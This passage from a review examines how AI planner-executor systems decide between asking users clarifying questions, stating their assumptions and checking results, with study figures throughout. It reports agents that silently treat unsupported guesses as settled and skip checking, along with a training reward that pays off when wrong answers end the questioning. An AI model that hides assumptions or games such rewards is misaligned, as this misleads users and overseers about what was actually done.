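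All seven models tested did better with questions, by an average of 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). But of the 700 comparisons, one for each model and task, 74.4% improved and 19.9% got worse. Asking can also increase computing costs. The estimated cost of a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from $0.99 to $2.22.

To find out when questions helped most, Feng and colleagues ran two of the models on 30 tasks and restricted questions to one stage at a time.

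| When the system could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only (one turn) | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only (three turns) | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Writing only (one turn) | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| All stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

One turn during planning helped both models more than three turns during research, which is the best direct evidence for asking early. For Llama, the planning turn alone produced 91% of the gain from asking at every stage, so later questions added little. For Gemini it produced only 44%, which suggests that an early question is sometimes not enough on its own.

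The scores probably overstate the benefit of asking somewhat, because the simulated user answered from the same report that the researchers used as the target, and a real user has no such document. When two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks, the score rose by 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the simulated user. Most of the benefit remained, though ten tasks are too few to put much weight on the difference.

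Luo and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could learn to ask the user better questions before research starts. The training rewarded questions that came close to something the user wanted but hadn't mentioned. It also favoured asking one thing at a time, and penalised repetition and irrelevance. After nine rounds, another model rewrote the request and passed it to a research product.

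The table shows the quality scores of the resulting reports on 50 requests from which the researchers had removed details.

| Research product | No questions | Product's own clarifying step | Trained model's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 42.1 |

The products' own clarification steps helped, but they missed most of what the simulated users wanted. Luo and colleagues measured the share of questions that addressed a hidden intention and the share of hidden intentions that the questions uncovered. OpenAI's step scored 7 to 11% on these measures and Qwen's 6 to 9%, while the trained model scored 27 to 36%.

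These numbers may be inflated. The researchers derived some of the hidden intentions from the criteria used to grade the reports, so a good question could uncover part of the marking scheme. A fairer test paired research tasks with profiles of real users and left the requests intact. The trained model's questions still improved the personalisation score for all four products, by 0.4 to 0.8 points from starting scores of 5.3 to 6.6. Qwen's own clarifying step lowered that score from 5.73 to 4.59, so a clarifying step that asks poor questions can be worse than having none.

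Report quality improved as the limit rose from three rounds to nine, then fell at twelve, but the scores did not include the user's time, and nine rounds take much longer than one question. An open-ended research report may have enough unsettled points to justify a long conversation. For the sales note, nine rounds would probably take longer than the 11 minutes they could save.

### When the planner knows too little to ask

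A planner can only ask about a gap it recognises, and it may know less about the subject than the executors do. A planner unfamiliar with accounting might not realise that "sales" could mean two different figures. Luo and colleagues tested their trained model on expert-written research tasks, many of which needed up-to-date knowledge, for instance about recent AI models. Its questions raised report quality by only 1.7 to 2.9 points, and most other questioning methods gained little. The researchers suggest that a model without current knowledge of a topic has trouble working out what is ambiguous about it.

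A natural objection is that the planner should search before it asks. In the travel experiments, a model that judged only from the conversation was right about whether to ask in 76.8% of turns. The same base model, trained to use search results as well, was right in 99.4%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of training, but search results would help because the planner can't tell from a request alone that every hotel of the kind it mentions is full.

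*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to household robots. The system searches a symbolic model of the building for the objects and rooms mentioned in an instruction, and asks the user if something remains unclear. It then turns the instruction into a formal goal, splits the goal into subgoals and uses a conventional planning program to find the actions. When given ten impossible instructions, such as fetching a skateboard from a house that had none, it asked for clarification or an alternative in nine cases.

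They also gave it ten ambiguous instructions, including a request for "the book I was reading yesterday" that did not identify the book. When a person answered the system's questions, its plans reached the goal in 8 of the 10 tasks. When every question received the same automatic reply to make reasonable assumptions and continue, they reached it in only 1. The system still produced plans for 8 of the 10 tasks under the automatic reply, and all eight could run without an error, but at least seven did not achieve what the instruction asked for.

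The size of that gap is partly due to the choice of tasks. Searching a house won't reveal what someone was reading yesterday, so a guess will often fail, whereas many everyday ambiguities have a likely default. But the experiment shows that an executable plan is poor evidence that the planner interpreted the request correctly.

Looking first won't help a planner that can't identify what to look for. Before dividing the task, such a planner could show the request to a specialist executor and ask what information the work would require. This uses some computing time but none of the user's time.

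### Ambiguity that appears during the work

Some questions can't be asked early because they only come up during the work. Suppose the data executor finds that a large German contract, signed in October, was cancelled in November. It is then unclear whether the contract should count towards the quarter's bookings, but even at a perfect checkpoint, the planner would have had no reason to ask about this.

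*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a test built around such cases. It has 211 questions that each take several searches in sequence, with 463 ambiguities placed at particular steps. For example, a description might fit several films, and the agent discovers this only when it searches for the film. The test used single search agents with no executors, and a simulated user held a clue to resolve each ambiguity.

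The researchers compared what nine models did at 146 of the ambiguous steps. On average, agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. The agents chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may reflect which steps prompted a question, but more searching was still a poor replacement for asking.

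DiscoBench weakens the case for an early checkpoint less than it first appears to. Tao and colleagues created the ambiguities by making the wording of the questions vaguer, so the vague phrases were there from the start. A short trial search before the task is divided could expose some of the ambiguities, particularly those at the first step. It would miss those that depend on the result of an earlier search, such as the cancelled contract.

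A supporter of early questions can accept this. The wrong quarter affects everything, while the contract affects one figure and perhaps a sentence of the note, so it makes sense to settle the quarter first and deal with the contract when it turns up. The objection does rule out treating one early checkpoint as permission to ask nothing afterwards.

### Showing the user a plan

The planner can show the user its plan and wait for approval instead of asking a question. Users of Gemini Deep Research and GitHub Copilot can review a plan and request changes by chat, as He and colleagues note. Their prototype, AmbiPOM, displays the tasks as a graph that users can edit by hand. They can reword a task, give it to a different agent, or split it in two.

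Approving a plan helps catch misreadings only if the plan shows how the planner read the request, which it can easily fail to do. All eight readings of the sales request produce the same graph: get the data, analyse it, draw the chart, write the note. A manager who sees these four boxes will approve them whichever quarter the planner has chosen. If the first box contains "EU bookings, 1 July to 30 September", the manager can object if that is wrong. So the planner should show the details on which the readings differ, even if they look too minor for an outline.

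Even a well-labelled plan is more work for the user to check than a question is to answer, because the user has to find the doubtful detail among correct ones instead of having it pointed out. Suppose the manager would catch half of the planner's misreadings by reviewing the plan. The chance of a wrong note then falls from 19% to 9.5%, which saves 5.7 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 for a question that settles both open points. If the plan also takes 3 minutes to read, approval is still worthwhile, but barely.

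It is unknown whether people would catch half. In a study by He and colleagues, 13 people from an industrial research lab repaired faulty plans, and 10 of them preferred to inspect and correct a plan before running it. But as the sessions went on, tired participants began to accept plausible results they would have checked earlier. These participants had clear questions to answer, and their task was to repair the plans. A manager who expects the system to have understood the request will probably look less closely.

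A planner can make the user's job easier by asking for approval of the goal instead of the steps. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a factory assistant that does this. A language model matches the user's request to a formal description of the goal, and the user confirms it before a solver looks for a plan. The assistant is built around a router and has no executors to brief, but a planner could use the same check. In the sales example, the planner would show the manager a three-line specification giving the period, the measure and the region. The manager could check this faster than a graph of tasks, and would be much more likely to notice that the months were wrong.

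## The case for asking at each handoff

Some questions, like the one about the cancelled German contract, come up only once an executor starts work. Suppose the manager has confirmed the fiscal quarter, and the planner has asked the data executor for bookings in the EU countries from August to October. Each sale in the database has two country fields, one for the customer and one for the sales office. A contract that the Paris office signed with a Moroccan customer counts as an EU booking by the office field but not by the customer field. The planner has never seen the database, so it had no reason to raise this with the manager.

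Messages between agents can also lose or distort information that was clear when the work began. The sales task involves at least eight handoffs, because each of the four executors receives a brief and returns a result. If every message has a 3% chance of a damaging omission or error, all eight arrive intact only 78% of the time. A check that repaired three quarters of these faults would raise that figure to 94%. On this view, every handoff needs its own clarification checkpoint.

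An early version of the idea appeared in ChatDev, a 2024 system whose agents play the roles in a software company. When one agent gave another an instruction, the second agent asked for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before answering. It put these questions to the first agent, not to the user.

### Four kinds of faulty message

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed the idea furthest in *AgentAsk*. They began with an audit of 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems, in which annotators labelled errors message by message and sorted them into four types. The annotators mostly agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

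| Type of error | Share of errors | Example from the paper | In the sales request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap: the message omits something the receiver needs | 29.1% | A plan for a program ignores the case of empty text, which would crash it | The brief doesn't specify which country field to use |
| Referential drift: a word or symbol changes its meaning between messages | 27.3% | Tank found 20 fewer eggs than in Tank's own first round, but an agent subtracts 20 from Emma's total | "The period" means August to October in one brief and July to September in another |
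| Signal corruption: a wrong value or fact travels on as if it were right | 36.8% | A student reads a third of a 120-page book, then a quarter of the remainder. An agent takes a quarter of the whole book and reports 50 unread pages instead of 60 | The table counts one contract twice |
| Capability gap: the task goes to an agent that can't do it well | 6.8% | An "economist" agent gives a tree's growth as "2 years" instead of 21 metres | The chart executor has to explain why bookings rose |

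These shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of errors, not how often a message contains one. The mix also depends on the tasks. In Lin and colleagues' later experiments, data gaps made up 36.8% of errors and signal corruption 30.9%. The types also overlap, since the mistake about the book could equally count as referential drift.

The audit covers messages between agents, so it leaves out the user's request to the planner. If the planner misreads that request and repeats the mistake in every brief, an annotator who doesn't know what the user meant will find nothing wrong.

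### How AgentAsk chooses a question

AgentAsk is a small language model that inspects each message before the receiving agent acts on it. The rest of the system is unchanged. The model receives the user's query or the current subtask, the names of the sender and receiver, the message, and their recent exchange. It outputs a decision on whether to ask, the agent to ask, and the question. If it decides not to ask, the message goes through. Otherwise, it sends the question to that agent and delivers the reply to the receiver.

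For the program that would crash on empty text, AgentAsk asked the programming agent whether the function should handle that case explicitly. The agent then added a rule for it.

The formal goal is to choose questions that maximise E[*U*] while keeping E[*C*] ≤ *B*, where *U* measures success on the task, *C* measures the tokens and delay the questions add, *B* is the budget, and E is the average over many runs. The rule *p* × *L* > *c* sets a threshold for each question, whereas a budget limits the total tokens and delay.

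AgentAsk learns this in two stages. In the first, a stronger model labels each logged handoff with a type of error (or none), an agent to ask and a question, and AgentAsk learns to reproduce these labels. But imitation covers only the logged cases, and it doesn't train AgentAsk on the results of its own questions.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, AgentAsk asks questions in live runs and receives rewards. At each handoff, the main part of the reward is

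*α* × *g* − *λ* × max(*n* − 1, 0).

*g* is 1 if AgentAsk asks and the handoff then needs no further question, −1 if it asks and the handoff still needs another, and 0 if it does not ask. *n* counts recent questions, so the first adds no penalty and each later one increases it. The constants *α* and *λ* set the weight of each part. AgentAsk also gets a small bonus for well-formed output and a reward at the end of the run if the final answer is right. This last reward counts for more as training goes on.

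This scheme can reward misreadings, because a reply earns the full value of *g* if it ends the questions, whether or not it is correct. A planner that firmly gives the wrong quarter would end them just as well as one that gives the right quarter. Only the reward for the final answer distinguishes the two cases, and that requires tasks with known answers.

Most of AgentAsk's accuracy gain came from the rewards at each handoff. On a set of short programming tasks, one multi-agent system solved 79.0% without a clarifier and 83.6% with AgentAsk. When Lin and colleagues kept only the reward for the final answer, the system solved 79.7%. Without the penalty for repeated questions, it solved 81.3% and the runs took longer. Across three systems and five benchmarks, training by imitation alone changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.1 points, compared with gains of 1.6 to 4.5 points after reinforcement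 learning.

### What the questions gained

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing frameworks: GPTSwarm, AFlow, MaAS and MasRouter. These frameworks choose or search for an arrangement of agents to suit a problem, which needn't include a planner that divides a user's request. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and AgentAsk ran on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to add little cost. For comparison, they also used GPT-5 as the clarifier. The table gives averages over the four frameworks.

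| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy without a clarifier | Gain with AgentAsk (points) | Gain with GPT-5 as clarifier (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 92.4% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 51.2% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 82.4% | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91.3% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| MBPP | Programming | 79.2% | 4.3 | 5.7 |

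The gains were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the 20 comparisons with a different random seed and sampling temperature, AgentAsk improved accuracy in 19 of them.

AgentAsk's average gains were 3.29 to 3.45 points, depending on the framework, and its largest gain on any one benchmark was 4.51 points. It added less than 10% to the cost and usually less than 10% to the running time, though the delay reached 19% in one case. The published abstract reports an improvement of up to 4.69% with added cost and delay below 10%. But in the results, 4.69 points is the average gain on MaAS with GPT-5 as the clarifier, and GPT-5 added 18 to 44% to the cost and 21 to 40% to the running time.

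It is also unclear how much of the gain came from asking. In the book problem, AgentAsk asked whether "one quarter" referred to the remainder after Monday "rather than the whole book". That question contains the correction, so a note pointing out the mistake might have worked equally well. The gain also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. With GPT-4o mini, the model behind the agents themselves, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 to 6.1 for GPT-5 in the same systems. So part of the benefit may come from having a better model check the work. A builder who wants fewer errors may not care whether the gain comes from asking or checking, but checking can't supply a fact that only the user knows.

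### When the other agents don't know either

The benchmarks contain few ambiguous requests. Each problem has one accepted answer, and its text normally includes everything needed to reach it. AgentAsk also had no way to question a user, and Lin and colleagues leave human feedback to future work. The experiments therefore measure how well questions restore information that was in the problem but was lost or garbled between agents. In the sales example, the system never had information about which quarter the manager meant.

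In one of the paper's examples, a recipe needs 10 cups of water, 16 cups of flour and 8 teaspoons of salt, and the task is to find the "combined total". An agent converted the salt to cups and got about 26.17. AgentAsk asked whether to convert the teaspoons, and the agent that received the question decided not to, added the three numbers and got 34. The paper presents this as a repaired error, but nobody had found out what whoever wrote the problem wanted. The agents had replaced one reading of the problem with another, and a cook might well prefer the first.

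The tree problem is similar. The question is "how long" the tree has grown, and AgentAsk told another agent that the user wanted the increase in height. This was probably right, but AgentAsk was still guessing what the user meant.

Lin and colleagues also report that one question was enough to settle 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of signal corruption errors, but only 58.3% of referential drift errors, the type closest to a dispute over what "last quarter" means. Even that last figure may be too high, because a wrong reply can also end the questions.

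A planner that has already misread the request is in the same position as the agent with the recipe. Suppose the data executor doubts its dates and asks, "Is July to September right?" The planner looks at its plan, finds July to September, and confirms it. The executor had good reason to ask, but the reply came from the same misreading as the brief. If the planner's default for the quarter had a 10% chance of being wrong, that chance is unchanged after the question, so the value of asking, (*p* − *p*′) × *L*, is zero.

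An executor that has a doubt should say what caused it, because this can get a better response. For example, it might write, "The company's reports end the quarter in October. Should I use August to October instead?" The planner then has evidence that it lacked when it wrote the brief, and may look up the fiscal calendar or go back to the manager.

The planner can properly answer many other questions alone. If the chart brief leaves out the months and the manager has already confirmed them, the planner can supply them in seconds. The specification marks which details the manager has confirmed. For anything else, the planner has to look up the answer or consider asking the manager.

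The planner has to filter the questions, because checks at every handoff produce false alarms. If each of the eight checks has a 10% chance of raising a needless question, at least one will come up in 57% of sales notes. If each question takes 3 minutes of the manager's time, forwarding them all would take an average of 2.4 minutes per note. The planner could answer most of them from the specification and combine the rest into one message if the executors can wait.

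### Getting the question to the user

When an executor has a doubt that only the user can settle, it has to ask the planner, which then has to ask the user and pass the answer back. (Executors could also question the user directly, as in one condition tested by Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *MAC*.) The executor must be able to pause for the answer without abandoning its work or falling back on a guess.

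The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in 2025 as a standard way for agents to delegate tasks to each other, has a state for such a pause. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the version its developers froze in March 2026, lists "input required" as one of two states that interrupt a task without ending it. By default, a planner that sends a task waits until the executor finishes or enters one of these states. When the executor asks about the country field, the planner's call therefore returns with the question. The planner replies with the same task identifier, and the executor continues. *Life of a Task* (A2A Project) describes the same interruption in an earlier version of the protocol.

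A completed task accepts no further messages, so if the data executor guesses, delivers a table and marks the task as completed, the planner has to start a new task to correct the table.

The protocol allows the pause but does not specify who answers. Documentation from the software company MuleSoft describes a chain of brokers, agents that pass work to other agents. When a broker lower in the chain needs more information, the one above it provides the input. AG2's *Advanced*, a guide to a framework for building agents, shows the planner's software passing the executor's question to a person and continuing with the reply. Both systems can support the "input required" state, but in MuleSoft's the manager may never hear of the question.

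Tools can raise questions too. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to servers that provide tools and data, such as the company's sales database. Its process for asking the user something is called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the steps. The agent's software calls a tool, and the server returns a request for input instead of a result. The software shows the user a form, and then repeats the original call with the user's reply attached. (In earlier versions, the server sent the question as a separate request and waited, as MCP Ruby SDK's *Elicitation* explains.)

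For the sales note, the database server could show the manager a form with a choice between "customer's country" and "sales office's country". Forms allow only simple fields, such as text, numbers and lists of options, so they suit this question better than an open one about what the board needs. The manager can decline or close the form, and the server has to handle both cases. The server can send the form only if the software that runs the agents supports elicitation.

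Because the question comes from a tool, this route can bypass the planner. The manager's choice goes back to the server with the data executor's call, and the planner may see only the finished table. If so, it cannot copy the manager's choice into the other briefs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes a stricter approach. Its main agent can pause and show the user one to four multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic, the software can wait indefinitely for the reply, or save the session and resume later. But Claude Code's executors, called subagents, can't use this tool, even if a builder lists it among their tools. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that such tools depend on the main conversation's interface or state. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation and keeps all of its parent's tools.

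Subagents can still ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a subagent needs approval to run a command, Claude Code shows the request in the main session and names the subagent. A user may therefore have to approve a database query even though the subagent cannot directly ask which quarter the query should cover.

Builders can let a subagent reach the user indirectly by instructing it to return a question as its result when it lacks something important. The main agent then asks the user and resumes the subagent with the answer. A resumed subagent keeps its full history, including its earlier tool calls, so it doesn't have to start again. This doesn't work for the built-in Explore and Plan subagents, which can't be resumed.

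### Getting the answer to every executor

Suppose the manager chooses the customer's country. The data executor needs this answer for its query, and the text executor needs it to explain in the note what "European" means. The analysis executor may have started comparing sales offices, which no longer makes sense. In a hub-and-spoke system the executors can't pass the answer to one another, so the planner has to update the specification, work out which briefs the answer affects, and send those executors corrections.

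This is easier if the planner can reach executors while they work. The planner in Anthropic's 2025 research product couldn't, but the main agent in Claude Code can send a correction to a running subagent, which treats it as part of its instructions. Some subagents also receive a list of other named agents they can message directly. That would let the data executor inform the text executor without going through the planner, although the list is fixed when the subagent starts, so it omits any agent named later. If executors message each other directly, the planner may also continue to work from a specification they have abandoned.

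Each part of this route can fail. Let *d* be the chance that an executor notices the planner's misreading and asks about it, *f* the chance that the planner forwards the question and gets a correct answer, and *s* the chance that the answer reaches every executor that needs it. The system corrects a misreading with probability *r* = *d* × *f* × *s*, where *f* and *s* are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

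In the earlier sales example, the chance of a misreading is 30% and each of the four executors is 95% reliable. If *d* and *f* are 0.5 and *s* is 0.9, *r* is about 0.23, and the chance of a correct note rises from 57% to 63%. If all three are 0.9, it rises to 75%. An early question that cuts the chance of a misreading to 5% raises it to 77%, with no work to redo. For the meaning of "last quarter", then, questions at the handoffs have to work almost perfectly to match one good question at the start. But the planner couldn't have asked about the country field at the start, so for that choice even an unreliable route to the manager helps.

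## The case for acting without a question

Every way of asking the manager assumes that the manager is available to answer. A manager who types the sales request on the way to a flight may not see a question for six hours. If the planner acts on its best guess instead of waiting for the reply, it has a draft ready when the manager lands.

Some people would also rather not answer questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether personal assistants remember how their users like to work. One preference a user may have in the test is "infer", which means the assistant starts work without asking questions and fills any gaps with safe defaults.

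Asking a question can even cause a task to fail. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for simulated users, one agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking.

Those who favour acting argue that a planner can often make the question unnecessary. Under the rule *p* × *L* > *c*, a question is worth asking only if the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is greater than *c*. A planner can lower *p* by looking for the missing information, and lower *L* by making its guess easy to see and undo.

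### Exploring before planning

An agent can look up much of what a request leaves out. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates information that only the user has from information that an agent can check. Of 19,022 events in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 89.1% concerned information the agent could check and 10.9% information only the user had. Customer service consists largely of looking up orders and rules, so the share an agent can check is probably lower for a board note. The count also does not measure how much each piece of information matters.

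Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, describe a case where a planner resolved an ambiguity by exploring. They tested agents on 729 tasks in three business software systems and, in one comparison, set a single agent against a planner with one executor. The planner could read data from the live system but had instructions not to change anything. After its research, it wrote a numbered plan, which the executor carried out.

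One task was to create a customer record and let staff invoice that customer without a sales order. The record's "so_required" field was set to 0. The single agent took this to mean that no sales order was required, left the field unchanged and failed the task. The planner looked up the field's definition and found its label, "Allow Sales Invoice Creation Without Sales Order". The value therefore had to be 1, the opposite of what the field's name suggests. The planner included this in the plan with an explanation, and the executor set the field correctly.

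This is only one case, and the ambiguity was in the software, not the user's request. Bechard and colleagues say the planner "happened to" expose the label. A single agent with access to the software's manual completed the same task, so the success probably came from the research rather than the division of labour.

Research can also mislead an agent. When asked to order a laptop with certain software, an agent without the manual found a command that placed the whole order at once. An agent with the manual failed because it followed the manual's two-step procedure, which dropped the software options. On that system, access to the manual lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 73.6% to 67.3%. On the system with the invoice field, where the manual explains each type of record, access raised the rate from 67.6% to 72.3%.

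In the sales example, the planner could read the fiscal calendar, the database's field descriptions and the last four board notes before writing any briefs. The field descriptions would reveal the two country fields, which the data executor would otherwise encounter unexpectedly. The calendar gives the dates of the fiscal quarter but doesn't show which quarter the manager meant. The old notes are better evidence of that. If all four used bookings and fiscal quarters, the planner has good reason to do the same.

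Suppose the old notes cut the chance of error on each of these two points from 10% to 2%. The chance of a misreading is then about 4%, and the expected loss is 2.4 minutes. A question would take 3 minutes, so the planner should go ahead without asking.

Agents often skip exploration. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs by an agent using GPT-5 mini. When asked to delete a payment card from several apps, the agent deleted it from one and never checked the others. According to the paper, agents treat gathering information as optional when they are confident enough, even if their confidence is misplaced. A builder who wants a planner to explore should therefore make exploration a required stage, as Bechard and colleagues did.

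### Stating the assumption

When the records don't show which reading the user meant, the planner can choose one, state its choice and continue. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that flag their assumptions from those that treat unsupported information as established. In the sales example, the planner would deliver the note with the message "I took 'last quarter' to mean July to September."

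The benefit depends on whether the manager notices. Let *v* be the probability that the manager spots a wrong assumption, and suppose that correcting it then takes 5 minutes of the manager's time instead of 60. The expected loss is

*p* × (5*v* + 60(1 − *v*)).

If *p* is 19%, as it was before the planner read the old notes, and the manager notices 90% of the time, the expected loss is 2 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking a question. If the manager notices only 50% of the time, the loss rises to 6.2 minutes. Asking and acting without asking lose the same amount of time when *v*, the chance that the manager notices, is about 80%.

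The planner also has to detect when it is making an assumption. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in deep research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They first collected real questions from three junior researchers, who reworded each question until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final wording contained information that the original lacked. Of these original questions, 45% lacked the scope, 37% a technical term and 33% a preference about the answer.

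The study then used a language model to remove such details from questions in three existing test sets, and two of the researchers checked the rewrites. Three single agents that ran their own searches answered both versions, and another model scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. The table shows what the agents did when all the important details were missing.

| Test set | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Score, complete → incomplete question |
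|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 → 0.29 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| | Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 → 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | 0.48 → 0.31 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | 0.52 → 0.38 |
| | Tongyi | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.46 → 0.26 |
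| | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| | Tongyi | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 0.43 → 0.26 |

In most runs, the agents gave no sign that they noticed missing information. Leaving out a single detail could also lower scores. When only the scope was missing, Tongyi's score on ResearchQA fell from 0.84 to 0.68. Missing preferences usually lowered scores less.

One question asked about a drug that controls bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Yet across the study, the agents' sources supported their claims about as often as before. These reports resemble the sales note, whose figures are all correct but for the wrong quarter.

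The agents also took their search terms less from the user's question and more from words that appeared neither there nor in anything they had read. Wen and colleagues think the models were relying on what they had learned in training, much as the planners in *Lost in Delegation* did when they mistook a new novel for an old song.

Answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers by unaware agents in three of the four kinds of incomplete question. This suggests that stating a guess doesn't improve it, but it doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because agents miss gaps that are mild and easy to fill, and notice them when the request is really unclear. The experiment also left out the main benefit of a stated assumption, because no user could read and correct it.

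The high rates of unawareness are as much a problem for asking as for this approach. A planner that doesn't notice the two meanings of "last quarter" will neither mention its choice nor ask about it.

### Showing the paths not taken

When an agent states its assumption, the user still has to think of the alternatives and work out whether they matter. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) proposes displays that show, after the run, where the agent could have chosen differently and what would have happened.

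One study tested the idea with 48 people who had some training in statistics. Each person considered two research questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, there were nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from positive to negative. Each participant saw a single extreme result for one question. For the other, they saw either three results or all nine, along with the analytic choices behind them.

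The researchers measured how far each participant's stated belief moved towards the extreme result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Showing alternatives reduced this movement by 0.28 on average. Going from three alternatives to nine had a smaller additional effect. Few participants thought of alternatives unprompted. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis.

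Participants also spent 138 seconds longer on the display with several results and found it more demanding. That is most of the 3 minutes a question would take the manager, so the display may save little time, but the manager can look at it when convenient. The study measured how much people relied on one result, so we don't know how often users would notice an assumption that conflicts with their needs.

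For the sales request, the planner could have the data executor query both quarters and tell the manager that bookings rose 12% from July to September and 4% from August to October. This takes one extra query and shows the manager that the choice of quarter matters. If both figures were 12%, the manager could ignore the issue. Producing a full note for each of the eight readings would take far more work and give the manager eight notes to compare.

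### Where the assumption has to appear

In a system with executors, the planner has to state the assumption in the briefs as well as in the final answer. A brief with only "July to September" presents the dates as settled. If the planner instead writes "July to September (assumed; the manager wrote 'last quarter')", a data executor that comes across the fiscal calendar has a reason to report it.

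If the assumption appears only in the briefs, the manager never gets a chance to correct it. The text executor can easily leave it out, since its job is to write a clean note for the board and a remark about dates looks like clutter. The planner should list the assumptions from its specification in the message to the manager. It should also state the months in the note, in case the manager forwards the note without the message.

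The list of assumptions should be short and specific. "I made some assumptions about dates" gives the manager nothing to correct, and a list of twenty defaults would hide the one that matters. The planner should also record which briefs used each assumption. When the manager replies "fiscal quarter", the planner can rerun only the affected work.

### Checking results along the way

A wrong guess does less harm if the system catches it before the manager does. In VERIMAP, for example, the planner writes tests for the executors' results. An executor whose result fails gets an explanation and, by default, up to three attempts. If it still fails, the planner reads a record of what went wrong and writes a new plan, with a limit of five rounds.

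Xu and colleagues compared this with a single agent running GPT-4.1 and with two other teams. All the teams used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o mini for the executors.

| Test set | Single agent | Team without checks | Team with a general checker | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
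| Harder programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VERIMAP scored highest on all five sets, though it beat the single agent by only 0.4 points on competition mathematics. The results also depended on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VERIMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for a single agent running the same model.

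VERIMAP's tests often pass wrong answers, especially in mathematics. It got 59% of the competition mathematics problems wrong and accepted a wrong answer on 55% of all the problems. It also got 59% of the harder programming tasks wrong, but accepted a wrong answer on only 23% of all the tasks. Code is easier to test because a program can be run on examples, whereas a test of a mathematical answer may repeat the reasoning that produced it.

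None of these test sets was designed around ambiguous requests, so the scores mainly measure how well the tests catch executors' mistakes. Tests based on a misreading may still expose it, depending on what they compare the result with. A test that uses the planner's own dates cannot show that those dates are wrong.

A competition problem shows how a test written by the planner can catch a mistake that a general checker misses. The task was to decide whether there is a number *x* that never solves a given equation, whatever the value of *a*. The executor proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every *a*. VERIMAP's planner had supplied context from an earlier step and a short program to test the answer. The program caught the error, and the executor corrected it. In a similar run, the general checker missed this mistake because it was given only the latest step.

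The sales planner could likewise require the total to match the finance department's published European bookings for the last quarter. Finance reports by fiscal quarter, so a table for July to September would fail the test. The test can expose the planner's misreading of the quarter even though the same planner wrote it, because the figure comes from finance.

But VERIMAP would make the executor repeat the query before the planner reconsidered, and the planner might then look for a fault in the query and keep the dates it had assumed. It would help if the planner attached its assumption to the test: "If the totals differ, check the period first."

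### Keeping the user's words in view

The planner can also send the manager's request with each brief. This adds a few dozen tokens, and an executor with access to the fiscal calendar can then detect that "last quarter" and "July to September" may not match.

Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that this isn't enough. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. In Yan's example, a planner divides the task "build a Flappy Bird clone" between two executors. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird.

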